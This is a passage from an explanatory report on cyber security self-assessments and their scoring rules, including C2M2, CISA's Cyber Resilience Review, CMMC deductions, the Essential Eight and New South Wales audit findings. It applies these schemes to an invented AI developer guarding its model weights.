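The Department of Energy says a group has reached consensus when everyone feels heard and can support the proposed answer, even if some members disagree with it. The research engineer could therefore think the right answer is "no" but accept "incomplete" to keep the meeting moving, and the score would not show the objection. This is one reason both guides recommend keeping notes of the discussion. A later reader can then see that an answer was contested and check it.

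### What the group's answers rest on

The CRR is an interview, so the answers depend on what the people in the room know, remember and are willing to say. The Idaho National Laboratory, which distributes software for running the review, calls it a "non-technical" assessment. If the group says that the company has an access policy, the answer shows that they believe it has one. Someone could open the policy and check its date, but the pace of the interview discourages this.

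CISA offered technical checks as separate services. *Cyber Resilience Review (CRR) and CISA Cyber Assessments Overview*, a set of slides by Schaum, one of the agency's supervisory advisers, placed the CRR at the strategic end of the range, for executives. It placed vulnerability scans, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and network design reviews at the technical end, for the people who run the systems.

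The CRR is based on interviews, so managers can learn from it whether their staff give a consistent account of the company's security. This is useful, but they would need other evidence to know whether the account is true. The CISA fact sheet is therefore too generous when it lists "a verification of management success" among the review's benefits.

### The report, the plan and the next review

After the last question is answered, the software calculates a level for each domain and produces a report. The CRR report shows how mature each of the ten domains is and suggests improvements drawn from recognised standards. The C2M2 report also lists every practice the group rated as partially implemented or not implemented, with the notes.

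C2M2 facilitators usually present the main results on the same day. The Department of Energy observes that most participants are too tired by then for a detailed review, though they like to see something for their effort. The organisers read the results more closely afterwards, looking for weak areas and contradictory answers. For example, the developer's group might say that the company has no complete list of the copies of its weights, but also that it reviews access to every copy. The organisers can tell without outside evidence that at least one of those answers is wrong.

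The organisation then compares its results with a target, decides which gaps matter most and makes a plan. The energy department suggests weighing the cost of each improvement against the risk, the organisation's legal obligations, and the people and tools available. One senior person, often the sponsor, should be responsible for the plan and track its progress.

The developer's choice of attacker matters again when it decides which gaps to fix first. Suppose the report shows two gaps, an out-of-date training programme and a research cluster where 300 people can copy the weights. If each gap holds its domain at level 1, the scores don't show which to fix first. A developer familiar with RAND's benchmarks would start with the cluster.

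A score also goes out of date. CISA says the CRR describes an organisation only at the time of the review, and cautions against treating it as conclusive about the future. An organisation using C2M2 is expected to evaluate itself again and compare the results. But if different people attend the second time, the scores can change even if the security hasn't. A new research engineer who knows about more exceptions could lower the score in a year when the company improved its security. Keeping the notes from the first workshop and inviting some of the same people makes the comparison fairer.

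### What the government's advisers added

An organisation that ran the CRR alone got the same questions, scoring and suggested improvements as one that invited CISA. The facilitated version added an outside adviser who knew the review well. It also included a preparatory call, and after the review the adviser delivered a draft report, went through it with the organisation and supplied a final version. An employee leading the review for the first time has to learn the method from the guide, and may have to question the manager who appointed them.

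The other addition was a comparison with earlier participants, a part of the report that Schaum marks as "facilitated only". An organisation that sees others in the programme managing suppliers much better can use that as an argument to its board. But participants volunteered, so they may not be typical, and an organisation can be above average in a group that has poor security or overrates itself. An AI developer would have learned even less from the comparison, because CISA offered the review to infrastructure operators and to state and local governments, few of which have anything like model weights to protect.

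CISA no longer offers these sessions. In September 2026 the agency confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that its regional staff would stop performing the CRR and five other assessments. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said the agency was retiring "some legacy questionnaire assessments" to reduce redundancy. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of the second Trump administration. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's leaders had concluded that the assessments weren't worth their cost.

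CISA now directs organisations to its Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a much shorter list of priorities with a questionnaire. There were 38 goals when Schaum prepared his slides. Butera said the goals had the same objectives as the retired assessments and would produce better national data. Jeff Greene, a former head of CISA's cybersecurity division, disagreed. In his view, the older assessments measure where an organisation is, while the goals help it decide where to focus, and the two work best together. His distinction applies to short questionnaires generally. A list of 38 practices can show a company that it has neglected something basic, but it is less useful for judging whether the company will keep up its existing practices.

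The latest version of CISA's free assessment software no longer includes the CRR. An organisation can still use an older version to complete the review and generate a report, but nobody from the agency will help interpret it. This affects small organisations most. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Cybersecurity Dive that it wasn't clear who could provide a similar service at a price small organisations could afford. Alger (2026), in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*, reported that Denis Calderone, of the company Suzu Labs, apologised to people he had sent to the free services. The list of services may change again, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, described a new agency strategy that schedules a yearlong review of its capabilities.

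Defence contractors have had access to a review similar to the CRR, called the Cyber Resilience Analysis. The US defence department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) says that it also examines ten domains for one critical service, and that it is available as a one-day facilitated session or as a download.

### The British version, with a site visit

The UK's Secure Innovation Security Review is more relevant to protecting weights, because it is meant to stop foreign states and rival companies from stealing new technology. The government launched it in July 2025 for small and medium-sized companies in sensitive fields, including artificial intelligence. According to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, the current round is open until 31 January 2027, with more than 300 places, and the scheme should reach up to 1,000 organisations by 2029. Only companies with fewer than 250 people can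 apply, which excludes the largest AI developers but not a start-up with a valuable model.

A review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500 and the government the rest. The company picks a reviewer from an approved list. Reviewers need a recognised security qualification, and they must also complete training on the scheme and pass a knowledge check. Two government bodies wrote the framework that they use: the National Protective Security Authority, which is part of the security service MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre. It has six areas:

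- governance of security
- security culture
- risk management
- cyber security
- supply chains and partnerships
- incident management

The company does some preparatory work and then the reviewer visits in person. Under the CRR, by contrast, an organisation could complete the whole exercise without an outsider seeing the premises. The visit is important because the reviewer may notice an unlocked server room that nobody would have thought to mention. The reviewer then writes a report with recommendations for the company, which reviews the report and signs it off. Six months later the reviewer returns to find out what has improved.

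The scheme is somewhere between a facilitated review and an independent assessment. An outsider forms the judgement but doesn't carry out a full audit, and the recommendations are not binding. Innovate UK says the review doesn't include penetration testing and isn't a certification. It won't give companies a logo to display, in case customers mistake it for a certification mark.

Innovate UK justifies the scheme by arguing that better security makes an attack harder and detection more likely, so states will choose other targets. This is plausible for a company that is one of many with similar technology, but less so for a developer whose model a foreign state particularly wants.

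Published results of the scheme are limited. *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, the UK government's press release for the 2025 launch, reports that 98% of participants in the 2023 pilot said they now knew enough to identify the security threats to their business, and 98% committed to doing more about them. Business West, an organisation that promotes the scheme, adds that 89% thought their £500 was good value.

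These figures measure satisfaction, confidence and intentions. They don't show whether any company became harder to steal from, or whether it did what it had promised. Someone who feels able to identify threats may be wrong, and a short course of advice can raise confidence more than skill. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, also appears to have reversed the pilot's 98% result in the same press release, where he cited it as the proportion of businesses that lack the knowledge to identify threats.

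At the six-month follow-up, reviewers could count how many recommendations each company had carried out and check the evidence. The government would then know whether the reviews change what companies do, but it would still need a different kind of study to learn whether those changes prevent theft.

### What an adviser can and cannot correct

An experienced adviser can prevent many errors, including some that come from misreading the questions. For example, a group may answer "yes" because the company has bought a monitoring tool, when the question was whether anyone reviews what the tool records. An adviser who has heard the same mistake at other companies will ask who looked at the logs last week.

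An adviser may also notice when someone is missing from the meeting. If every answer about suppliers begins with "I think", the group needs someone from procurement, and the adviser can postpone that domain until they can attend. An employee in that role could do the same, but might be reluctant to tell a sponsor that the wrong people are in the meeting.

People also apply different standards when they answer. A head of incident response who has just had a bad month might answer "incomplete" to everything, while a head of IT might answer "yes" if the practice exists anywhere in the company. Unless someone holds them to the same definitions, the report will show IT as the stronger area when the two differ mostly in temperament. The problem is worse between companies, which is the main reason to trust comparisons of facilitated reviews more than comparisons of self-assessments.

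None of this can uncover a fact that nobody at the workshop knows. Suppose a researcher copied the weights to a storage server two years ago for an experiment and has since left. The participants will sincerely say that they have listed every copy. The adviser can ask how they know, which may reveal that they have never searched, but nobody there can tell the adviser about the server.

An adviser can't do much about a fact that someone knows but keeps quiet. An engineer who uses the emergency password most weeks may not want to mention it in front of the manager who wrote the rule against it. A good adviser might sense hesitation and ask for an example, or speak to people separately. If everyone stays silent, the assessment will show that the rule is being followed.

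A review needs evidence that doesn't depend on the people taking part. An access log would show how often an engineer used an emergency password, if the system records it. A search of the company's storage could find a forgotten copy of the model weights, which should be easier to spot than a stray document because of its size.

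## How answers are turned into scores

After a workshop, an organisation has to reduce a few hundred answers to a result that a manager can read in a minute. Most schemes use one of four rules: require every practice at a level before granting that level, subtract points for each gap, take an average, or use the weakest area's score as the result. The same answers can score well under one rule and poorly under another, so readers need to know which rule produced the result.

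### Levels that require every practice

C2M2 and the Cyber Resilience Review (CRR) both use cumulative levels. In C2M2, a domain reaches a level only if the group has rated every practice at that level, and every practice at the levels below it, as fully or largely implemented:

level of a domain = the highest k for which the organisation performs all practices at levels 1 to k

A domain is at level 0 if the organisation misses even one of its level 1 practices. The US Department of Energy's *C2M2 Self Evaluation Guide* gives the example of an organisation whose incident response and workforce domains are at level 0 because it has only partially implemented some of their most basic practices.

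Rating a practice "partially" rather than "largely" implemented can therefore lower a domain's level, while rating it "largely" rather than "fully" implemented has no effect. The US Department of Energy's *Version 2.1 Self-Evaluation Cheat Sheet* defines a largely implemented practice as complete but with a recognised opportunity for improvement, and a partially implemented one as incomplete, with several such opportunities. Suppose an AI developer reviews access to its model weights every quarter, but the last review was two months late and skipped one team. A group could reasonably choose either rating. If this is the last practice outstanding at level 2, their choice decides whether the domain reaches that level.

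The CRR groups each domain's specific practices into goals. An organisation achieves a goal only if it answers "yes" to every practice in it, and it reaches level 1 in a domain when it achieves all of that domain's goals. Levels 2 to 5 depend on 13 questions that the CRR repeats for every domain, and each level requires all the levels below it.

An "incomplete" or a missing answer counts the same as a "no". In the invented workshop described earlier, the group settled on "incomplete" for access reviews, but a "no" would have left the domain at the same level. CISA's *Cyber Resilience Review (CRR) Question Set with Guidance* (2020) allows a "yes" to that question only if the organisation reviews access to all the assets that support the critical service. A developer that reviews access to 39 of its 40 systems must answer "incomplete", and its asset management domain stays at level 0 however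 well it does everything else.

Small gaps can therefore lower a score considerably. In one of CISA's examples, an organisation performs 95% of the asset management practices and still doesn't reach level 1. In another, a company lacks only written standards and guidelines for its controls management, and would go straight to level 5 by adding them. CISA describes the levels as an approximation, more useful for comparing domains and deciding where to improve than as exact proof of capability in any one domain, which would take a formal appraisal.

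A cumulative rule is strict for good reason, because advanced practices often depend on basic ones, such as keeping a list of every copy of the weights. Under this rule, a developer can't make up for a missing list by buying an expensive monitoring tool.

But the rule also discards information. A supplier domain might have 14 practices, with four at level 1, six at level 2 and four at level 3. A developer that performs every practice except one at level 2 has completed 93% of them, while a developer that performs only the four level 1 practices has completed 29%, yet both are rated level 1. CISA's report gives both the level and the percentage of practices completed in each domain, and CISA advises organisations to read the two together.

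Levels from different schemes aren't interchangeable, so a developer that advertises "level 3" without naming the scheme tells its customers very little. Level 3 is the top of C2M2's scale but the middle of the CRR's. The requirements for level 1 also differ. In C2M2's domain for managing the security programme, only two of the 24 practices belong to level 1, whereas an organisation needs all 30 specific practices to reach level 1 for asset management in the CRR.

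### Points deducted for each gap

The US defence department scores its contractors by deduction. Contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must meet the 110 requirements of a standard called NIST SP 800-171. The standard doesn't rank its requirements, so the department's assessment method assigns weights to them. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reprints the method. A contractor starts at 110 and loses points for every requirement it has not met:

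score = 110 − (5a + 3b + c)

Here a, b and c are the numbers of 5-point, 3-point and 1-point deductions.

| Points lost | What the gap could lead to | Example of a requirement | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network, or removal of protected information | Limit system access to authorised users | 44 |
| 3 | A specific and confined effect | Encrypt protected information on mobile devices | 14 |
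| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | Prevent the reuse of user identifiers for a set period | 51 |
| No score possible | The assessor has nothing to assess | Have a written system security plan | 1 |

A contractor with only a security plan would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points and score −203. A score of 0 is easy to misread because the scale goes so far below zero. A contractor that misses 22 of the 5-point requirements and meets the other 88 requirements scores 0.

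The method gives partial credit for only two of the 110 requirements. A contractor loses 3 points instead of 5 if it requires a second proof of identity only from administrators and people logging in remotely, or if it encrypts information with software that lacks the government's validation. Partial work on any other requirement earns no credit, and neither does a plan to finish it. However, a requirement counts as met if the exceptions to it are well managed. A contractor loses no points for a laboratory machine that can't meet a requirement if the security plan describes the machine and any compensating measures. It also loses none for encryption software that is no longer validated after an update, as long as it is properly dealing with the problem. A contractor can therefore score 110 while some of its machines don't meet every requirement.

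The *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the Code of Federal Regulations now includes the same scoring weights. CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the department's certification programme for contractors. Only Level 2 uses the weights. Level 1 has no points, and a contractor must meet every requirement to pass. At Level 3 each requirement is worth one point, and a contractor needs a perfect Level 2 score before it can begin the Level 3 assessment.

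Suppose an AI developer scores itself under the Level 2 rule and misses four 5-point requirements. Its score is 110 − 20 = 90. A second developer misses twenty 1-point requirements and also scores 90. The first may be failing to limit system access to authorised users, or letting anyone plug in a storage device, which the defence department warns could allow someone to remove protected information on a massive scale. The second may have only minor procedural lapses. In all, 20 different mixes of 5-point, 3-point and 1-point deductions produce a score of 90.

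The point values already allow for differences in severity, but the two developers deserve the same score only if a 5-point gap is exactly five times as harmful as a 1-point gap. The department explains why it sorted the requirements into three groups, but it chose the values 5, 3 and 1 by judgement. If it had chosen 10, 3 and 1, the first developer would score 70 and the second would still score 90.

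Subtracting points for each gap also makes sense only if the harms from separate gaps add up, and the department's own example suggests they don't. The department explains that failing to limit system access to authorised users makes all the other access control requirements ineffective, yet a contractor with only that gap scores 105.

Fixed scoring weights also assume that a gap does the same harm in every organization. An organization loses 3 points for failing to encrypt a mobile device because the failure exposes only the information on that device, not the network. This makes sense for a contractor with thousands of documents spread across many machines. But if an engineer at an AI developer carries a complete copy of the model weights on an unencrypted portable drive, losing the drive exposes the whole asset, so the developer should weight that gap far more heavily. Giving every requirement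 the same weight doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that all gaps are equally harmful.

### Averages of levels

An average adds up the results and divides by their number. A weighted average first multiplies each result by its importance:

weighted average = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The US Department of Energy accepts several ways for large organisations to combine scores from parts of their business that were evaluated separately. In its example, a gas company with production, pipeline and distribution divisions can average the divisions' levels, weight the average by each division's importance, or take the lowest level that any division reached in each domain. The department adds that it may be better not to combine the scores if the result would be misleading.

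Other organisations average across domains. Take an invented AI developer with these five C2M2 results:

| Domain | Level |
|---|---|
| Access management | 3 |
| Incident response | 3 |
| Workforce | 3 |
| Vulnerability management | 2 |
| Suppliers | 1 |

A developer that scores 3 in three domains, 2 in a fourth and 1 for suppliers has an average of (3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2.4. If it decides that suppliers matter three times as much as any other domain, because a cloud company holds copies of its weights, the average falls to (3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 × 1) ÷ 7 = 2.0, even though its security hasn't changed.

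Averaging individual answers instead of domain scores unintentionally gives more weight to domains with more questions. The CRR asks about 30 specific practices in asset management and eight in situational awareness, so an average over those questions gives asset management nearly four times the influence. The number of questions reflects how finely the designers divided a subject, not necessarily its importance.

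A more basic problem is that maturity levels are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distance between levels. Finishing positions in a race work the same way, since the runner-up may be a second or an hour behind the winner. Averaging maturity levels treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 2 to level 3, though nobody has established that the two are equal.

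This can change which of two developers looks better. Suppose a second developer has levels 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Its average is 2.2, slightly below the first developer's 2.4. But perhaps most of the benefit comes from moving from level 1 to level 2, and level 3 adds only a little more. An assessor could reflect that by giving levels 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 5 and 6. The levels are still in the same order, but the first developer's average is now 4.8 and the second's is 5.2, so the second looks better.

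A company that keeps the same questions, scope and weights can use its average score to see roughly whether it is improving, because progress in any domain raises the average. It is much harder to justify claiming that a company scoring 2.4 has better security than one scoring 2.2.

### The lowest result decides

Australia's Essential Eight is a set of eight protective measures, such as installing security updates promptly and running only approved software. Its three maturity levels are based on the skill of the attacker, which makes them more like RAND's Security Levels than C2M2's levels. Level 1 is meant to protect against attackers who use widely available tools and are not after a particular victim.

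The scoring rule is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*. An organisation chooses a target level, and an assessor judges every control that the eight measures require at that level. If one control is ineffective, the organisation has not implemented that measure, and if it has not implemented one measure, it can't claim the level. The weakest measure therefore sets the result:

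overall level = the lowest of the individual levels

The directorate treats the eight measures as a package. An organisation that has never shown it meets level 1 should not begin an assessment for level 2, even if most of its measures are more advanced.

Applying this rule to the five domains would give the developer in the example an overall level of 1. The next table shows how two possible improvements would affect the average and the lowest level.

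| Situation | Profile | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assessed | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Vulnerability management rises to 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Suppliers rise to 2 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 | 2 |

A manager can raise the average by choosing whichever improvement is cheaper, but raising the overall level under the lowest-result rule requires dealing with the suppliers.

The lowest result also avoids the problem of unequal steps, because it depends only on the order of the levels. It still requires levels in different domains to be comparable, and level 1 for workforce training may be much less serious than level 1 for access management. It can also be discouraging, because a company that raises four domains from 1 to 3 in a year will see no change in its score if the fifth stays at 1.

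Even a strict rule leaves room for judgement, because the assessor has to decide which exceptions to accept. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a low-risk server that an organisation can't update and plans to retire within two months. The organisation can still reach its target level because someone has taken responsibility for the risk and put strong substitute protections in place. Another organisation misses the level because it hasn't switched on a second log-in check for a cloud service, fearing that users will complain, and has simply accepted the risk. Under the same scheme, approval for an exception should last no more than a year.

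An organisation can reach the highest overall level and still be vulnerable. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) calls the Essential Eight a minimum set of preventive measures and warns that it will not stop every threat.

### What happens when the attacker chooses the route

Simple arithmetic with probabilities shows why one weak area can matter so much, although maturity levels and points scores are not probabilities.

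Suppose there are five routes to a developer's model weights, and each has some probability p that a particular criminal group would succeed by it. Assume that the routes are independent, so success or failure on one doesn't affect the others. The developer keeps its weights only if every route fails. The probability of that is the product of the separate chances of failure, so:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

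In an invented example, four routes to theft each have a 2% chance of success, and the fifth, through the cloud partner, has a 50% chance. The probability that all five fail is 0.98⁴ × 0.50, or about 46%, so the chance of theft is about 54%. The average chance per route is only 11.6%, which makes the developer look much safer than it is.

| What the developer does | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 54% |
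| Removes all risk from the four strong routes | 50% |
| Halves the risk of the weak route, to 25% | About 31% |
| Removes all risk from the weak route | About 8% |

Halving the risk of the one weak defence reduces the overall risk by about 23 percentage points, while perfecting the other four reduces it by about 4 points.

Assuming that the routes are independent is a simplification, because a stolen password may help with several routes at once, and an alarm on one may lead the defenders to shut the others. The assumption makes little difference in this example. However the routes are connected, the chance of theft is between 50%, the figure for the weakest route alone, and 58%, the sum of all five. Halving the risk of the weakest route lowers that range to between 25% and 33%, so that route deserves attention first whether or not the routes are independent.

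The probabilities are a bigger difficulty. RAND's feasibility scores are ratings, not probabilities, so a developer can't put them into this formula. The probabilities also change as attackers adapt. If the developer secures its cloud partner, the criminals may put more effort into bribing an employee, and that route's chance of success may rise from 2%.

The arithmetic only partly justifies the lowest-result rule, because several domains can protect the same route, and a thief then has to get past all of them. If the cloud partner's copies sit behind two independent barriers and each fails half the time, the thief succeeds in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of attempts. Adding a second barrier like this would be one way to halve the risk of the weak route in the example. A poor result for one barrier then matters less, since the other may still stop the thief.

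Weak incident response gives thieves more time on every route to the weights, but it isn't a route itself. The lowest-result rule works best when the weak domain leaves a complete route open, as unprotected copies at a partner would. The five levels alone don't show whether it does, so an assessor has to find out.

### Limits on claims without evidence

Every formula so far treats the answers as accurate. Some schemes also limit the credit an organisation can get for a claim it can't support.

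The *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) from the SANS Institute, a security training company, is a questionnaire about the security of AI systems. It has 15 questions in three areas (Protect, Utilize and Govern) and takes about ten minutes. Respondents score themselves on five stages, from Unaware to Optimizing. SANS tells them to score claims without documented evidence no higher than stage 2. A company that believes it is at stage 4 for controlling its AI agents, but has no document, policy or metric to support this, should give itself a 2.

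SANS also limits the overall result. The tool calculates a weighted average of the three areas, with weights that depend on the industry, and then applies two caps:

final stage ≤ Govern stage + 1

final stage ≤ lowest area's stage + 1

SANS uses caps to keep a strong area from hiding a serious weakness. Suppose a company is at stage 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern. With equal weights its average would be 4, but the caps reduce its score to 3. As worded, the cap based on the lowest area makes the cap based on Govern unnecessary, because Govern can never be lower than the lowest area. By stating the Govern cap separately, SANS still shows companies that it considers governance especially important.

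The lowest-area cap is a compromise between using the average and using the lowest result. Applying the cap to the AI developer with levels 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 would limit its overall level to at most 2, which is between its lowest level of 1 and its average of 2.4.

C2M2's definitions have an effect similar to an evidence cap, because level 2 requires documented practices. If the developer discovers that it has no written procedures for access management, that domain falls from level 3 to level 1. The average drops from 2.4 to 2.0, while the lowest level stays at 1.

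Rules like these depend on what counts as evidence. SANS accepts a policy, which the Australian Signals Directorate would usually call poor evidence. The directorate uses four grades:

- excellent: the assessor tests the control, for example by trying to run a program that it should block
- good: the assessor looks at the settings on the live system
- fair: the assessor looks at a copy of the settings, such as a screenshot
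- poor: the assessor reads a policy or listens to someone describe the control

An access policy for model weights that nobody had ever applied would still satisfy SANS's rule. To get excellent evidence, an assessor would log in with an ordinary employee's account and try to copy a harmless test file from where the developer keeps the weights.

The Code of Federal Regulations also bars CMMC assessors from accepting drafts, working papers or unofficial policies, so a developer that wrote its policy shortly before the assessment would at least need someone to approve it.

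The US defence department's method, as reprinted by the US Army Corps of Engineers, also puts a confidence label on each score. A contractor's self-assessment gets "low" confidence. The label becomes "medium" when department staff review the security plan, and "high" when they also examine evidence and watch demonstrations. This keeps the strength of the evidence separate from the score, whereas a cap combines them. A stage 2 under SANS's rule could mean that a company does little, or that it does a lot and has written none of it down.

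Caps can also be unfair to small organisations. The start-up described earlier, whose two founders guard their model well but write nothing down, would score low under a cap. But an outsider who has only the founders' word cannot tell them from two careless people who describe their security well, so some loss of credit is reasonable until somebody checks.

### One number or a profile

Boards and buyers often want a single score. A defence official choosing between 30 bidders can compare 30 numbers quickly, but would need a long time to read 110 results for each bidder. A single number also lets a buyer set in advance a minimum score that every bidder has to meet. A board that looks at security twice a year can see whether the number has gone up and ask why if it hasn't.

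Security is another reason to send out less detail. A full list of a developer's security gaps would help anyone planning to steal its model weights, and the list becomes harder to protect each time the developer sends it to another customer.

The assessment clause in the US Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* asks contractors for a summary score, such as 95 out of 110, and "NOT the individual value for each requirement". Contractors also report the date of the assessment and the date by which they expect to meet all the requirements. A buyer who sees 95 can't tell whether the contractor has three severe gaps or fifteen minor ones.

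Someone who has to improve security needs the score for each domain. A profile of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 shows that suppliers are the weakest domain, which an average of 2.4 doesn't. An overall level of 1 doesn't show where the problem is, and a company with all five domains at level 1 would get the same result. The US Department of Energy's C2M2 software can compare up to five evaluations domain by domain. A company could use it to compare its research cluster with its public service, or this year's results with last year's.

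A profile also makes it easier to see when a low level is deliberate. CISA gives the example of an organisation that hasn't ranked its buildings by importance, possibly because it has only one. Fixing this could raise its level without making it any safer. The Department of Energy says that organisations often aim too high because they believe they need the top level in every domain, and that this can raise costs without matching benefits. Comparing a profile with a target for each domain shows which gaps the organisation has chosen to accept, whereas a single score doesn't distinguish them from other gaps.

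Profiles have a weakness too, since people can quote them selectively. A sales team could advertise level 3 for access management and leave out the level for suppliers. Even an honest reader given ten domain levels may roughly average them without considering whether an average makes sense.

Organisations can report both an overall score and a score for each main area. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Spreadsheet*, which rates how well an organisation uses knowledge of real attackers, calculates both. The invented AI developer could tell its board: "We are at level 1 overall because of suppliers. Access management, incident response and workforce are at level 3, and vulnerability management is at level 2. The cloud partner's copies are in scope. These levels are based on answers staff gave in a workshop, and nobody has tested those answers."

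## How far self-reported scores hold up when checked

Checking a self-reported score requires someone else to rate the same practices from evidence and compare the two results. Auditors in New South Wales, Australia, did this for nine agencies and published the results. The UK government now does it for some of its most important computer systems, and the US defence department plans to require it of many contractors. These reviews used the same kinds of questions and scales that an AI developer would face, though none of them covered model weights.

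### Nine agencies in New South Wales

Government agencies in New South Wales rate their own security each year against a state policy. In the year to June 2020, the policy had 20 mandatory requirements, and agencies scored themselves on each using a five-point scale. They also rated themselves on the Essential Eight, an Australian set of protective measures. At level three on the policy's scale, an agency has documented a practice and carries it out regularly and consistently.

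According to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*, only five of the 104 agencies rated themselves at level three or above. The other 99 admitted that they followed some requirements in an ad hoc way or not at all.

The state's auditors then tested the answers of nine lead agencies, including those for health, education, transport and the treasury. According to an appendix to the Audit Office of New South Wales' 2021 report, *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy*, the auditors interviewed the staff who ran the controls, read the material each agency had used to support its answers, and examined technical settings, asset registers and budgets. By contrast, a workshop like the Cyber Resilience Review relies mainly on interviews.

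The auditors found overstatement at every one of the nine. The table combines figures from iTnews and FST Media, another trade news outlet.

| What the auditors found | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Overstated at least one of the 20 requirements | 9 of 9 |
| Could not support their Essential Eight ratings with evidence | 7 of 9 |
| Left the standard wording of their attestation unchanged, whatever their actual situation | 7 of 9 |
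| Reported an approved cyber security plan that did not exist | 2 of 9 |

"Nine out of nine" is less precise than it sounds. The nine agencies made 180 ratings between them, so "at least one" each could mean as few as nine wrong ratings, or 5%. It could also mean far more. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of which is likelier. If an agency has the same chance q of overstating each rating, and the ratings are independent, then:

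chance that all nine overstate at least one = (1 − (1 − q)²⁰)⁹

| Chance of overstating each rating | One agency overstates at least one | All nine do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 10% | 88% | 31% |
| 15% | 96% | 70% |

It would be surprising for all nine agencies to fail this test if they overstated only one rating in 20, but not if they overstated one in seven. The table is only a guide, because in practice the wrong ratings are probably concentrated in the less careful agencies. But it does show that all nine could fail even if most of their ratings were right.

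The Essential Eight results are harder to explain as occasional slips. Besides the missing evidence, the audit found that eight of the nine agencies had not implemented any of the eight measures at level three, which was the recommended baseline at the time. All nine fell short of level one on at least three measures.

The auditors found that seven agencies had not shown evidence for their ratings, but some of those ratings may still have been correct. An agency might install its security updates promptly and keep no record of it. The two missing plans are clearer errors.

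The public could not match the errors to particular agencies. Margaret Crawford, the state's Auditor-General, reluctantly agreed to remove their names because the agencies had not yet fixed the weaknesses.

### What happened after the audit

Cyber Security NSW, the branch of the Department of Customer Service that administers the policy, could have checked the scores. A circular of October 2020 said that it would begin auditing agencies in 2020–21, but by February 2023 it had not audited any self-assessments, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber Security NSW* (2023). This was despite the 2021 audit and a report by the branch's own consultant, who had found that agencies rated themselves in different ways. The self-assessments were the state's only measure of its agencies' security maturity, so unreliable scores would have given the government an unreliable view of its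 own security.

The Audit Office of New South Wales accepted that auditing every agency would be neither reasonable nor feasible, and suggested choosing agencies by risk. The state could probably have afforded to check all 104 agencies once. The 2021 audit cost an estimated A$237,000, or about A$26,000 per agency. At that rate, checking them all would cost about A$2.7 million, while Cyber Security NSW was receiving A$60 million over three years. Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money, but a few spot checks a year would have given the state some idea of the error rate in self-reported scores.

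The auditors asked the department to arrange reasonable assurance by June 2023 that the self-assessments were consistent and accurate. In 2024 Cyber Security NSW issued guidance on assurance, which agencies may use, and agencies had to report what checking they had done. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) gives the results:

- 59% had no independent assurance
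- 20% had an internal audit, by their own team or a hired firm
- 21% had independent assurance

These are shares of 66 reports, which together covered 177 agencies. Only about 14 of the reports were independently assured. Agencies submitted 110 reports the year before, but more departments now submit a single report for their whole portfolio. A combined report can hide a weak agency, much as an average can hide a weak domain.

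Some likely errors in the 2024 returns can be found without site visits. Agencies described their treatment of 22 serious risks as "substantially effective". Ten of those risks then fell to a moderate rating while the other twelve kept their earlier rating, so at the least, agencies were using the phrase to mean different things. In two other cases, managers had decided to accept a risk, yet its rating fell from extreme to high. The Audit Office of New South Wales says such inconsistencies may indicate inaccurate assessment.

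The returns also don't show whether a supplier met the requirements it handles for an agency. An AI developer that reported this way could leave out the cloud company that holds copies of its weights.

A correct answer can still mislead, because an organisation can truthfully say it has a policy even when that policy has gaps. The share of the state's local councils with a cyber security policy rose from 20% in the auditors' 2019 report to 74% in their 2024 report. When auditors looked closely at three councils that had policies, they found gaps in the documents, including a failure to say clearly who was responsible for core security functions.

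### Critical systems in the British government

Until 2023, British government departments completed an annual "security health check" against minimum standards introduced in 2018, and nobody inside or outside the department reviewed their answers. The Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office team that oversees government security, used the answers to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum standards in 2022. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the data behind that estimate as limited and subjective.

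In April 2023 the group introduced a scheme called GovAssure. Each department sets out its work and the threats it faces, then picks the critical systems it will assess. It agrees with the group which of two sets of security outcomes each system has to meet, depending partly on how likely it is to be a target. The department rates each system and supplies evidence. An independent assessor reviews both and writes a final report, and the department and the group agree on an improvement plan.

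By July 2024, 35 departments had rated 72 systems, and assessors had reviewed 58 of them, or 81%. The results showed low maturity across departments in several fundamental controls, including tracking equipment and software, watching for intrusions, and planning how to respond to an attack. The group told ministers that the risk to the government was extremely high. The National Audit Office concluded that the government's cyber resilience was lower than the government had estimated.

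This suggests that the earlier self-assessments were too favourable, but doesn't show by how much. The 25% estimate counted organisations that met one set of standards, while GovAssure rated individual systems against another. A department could have answered the old questions correctly and still done badly on the new ones.

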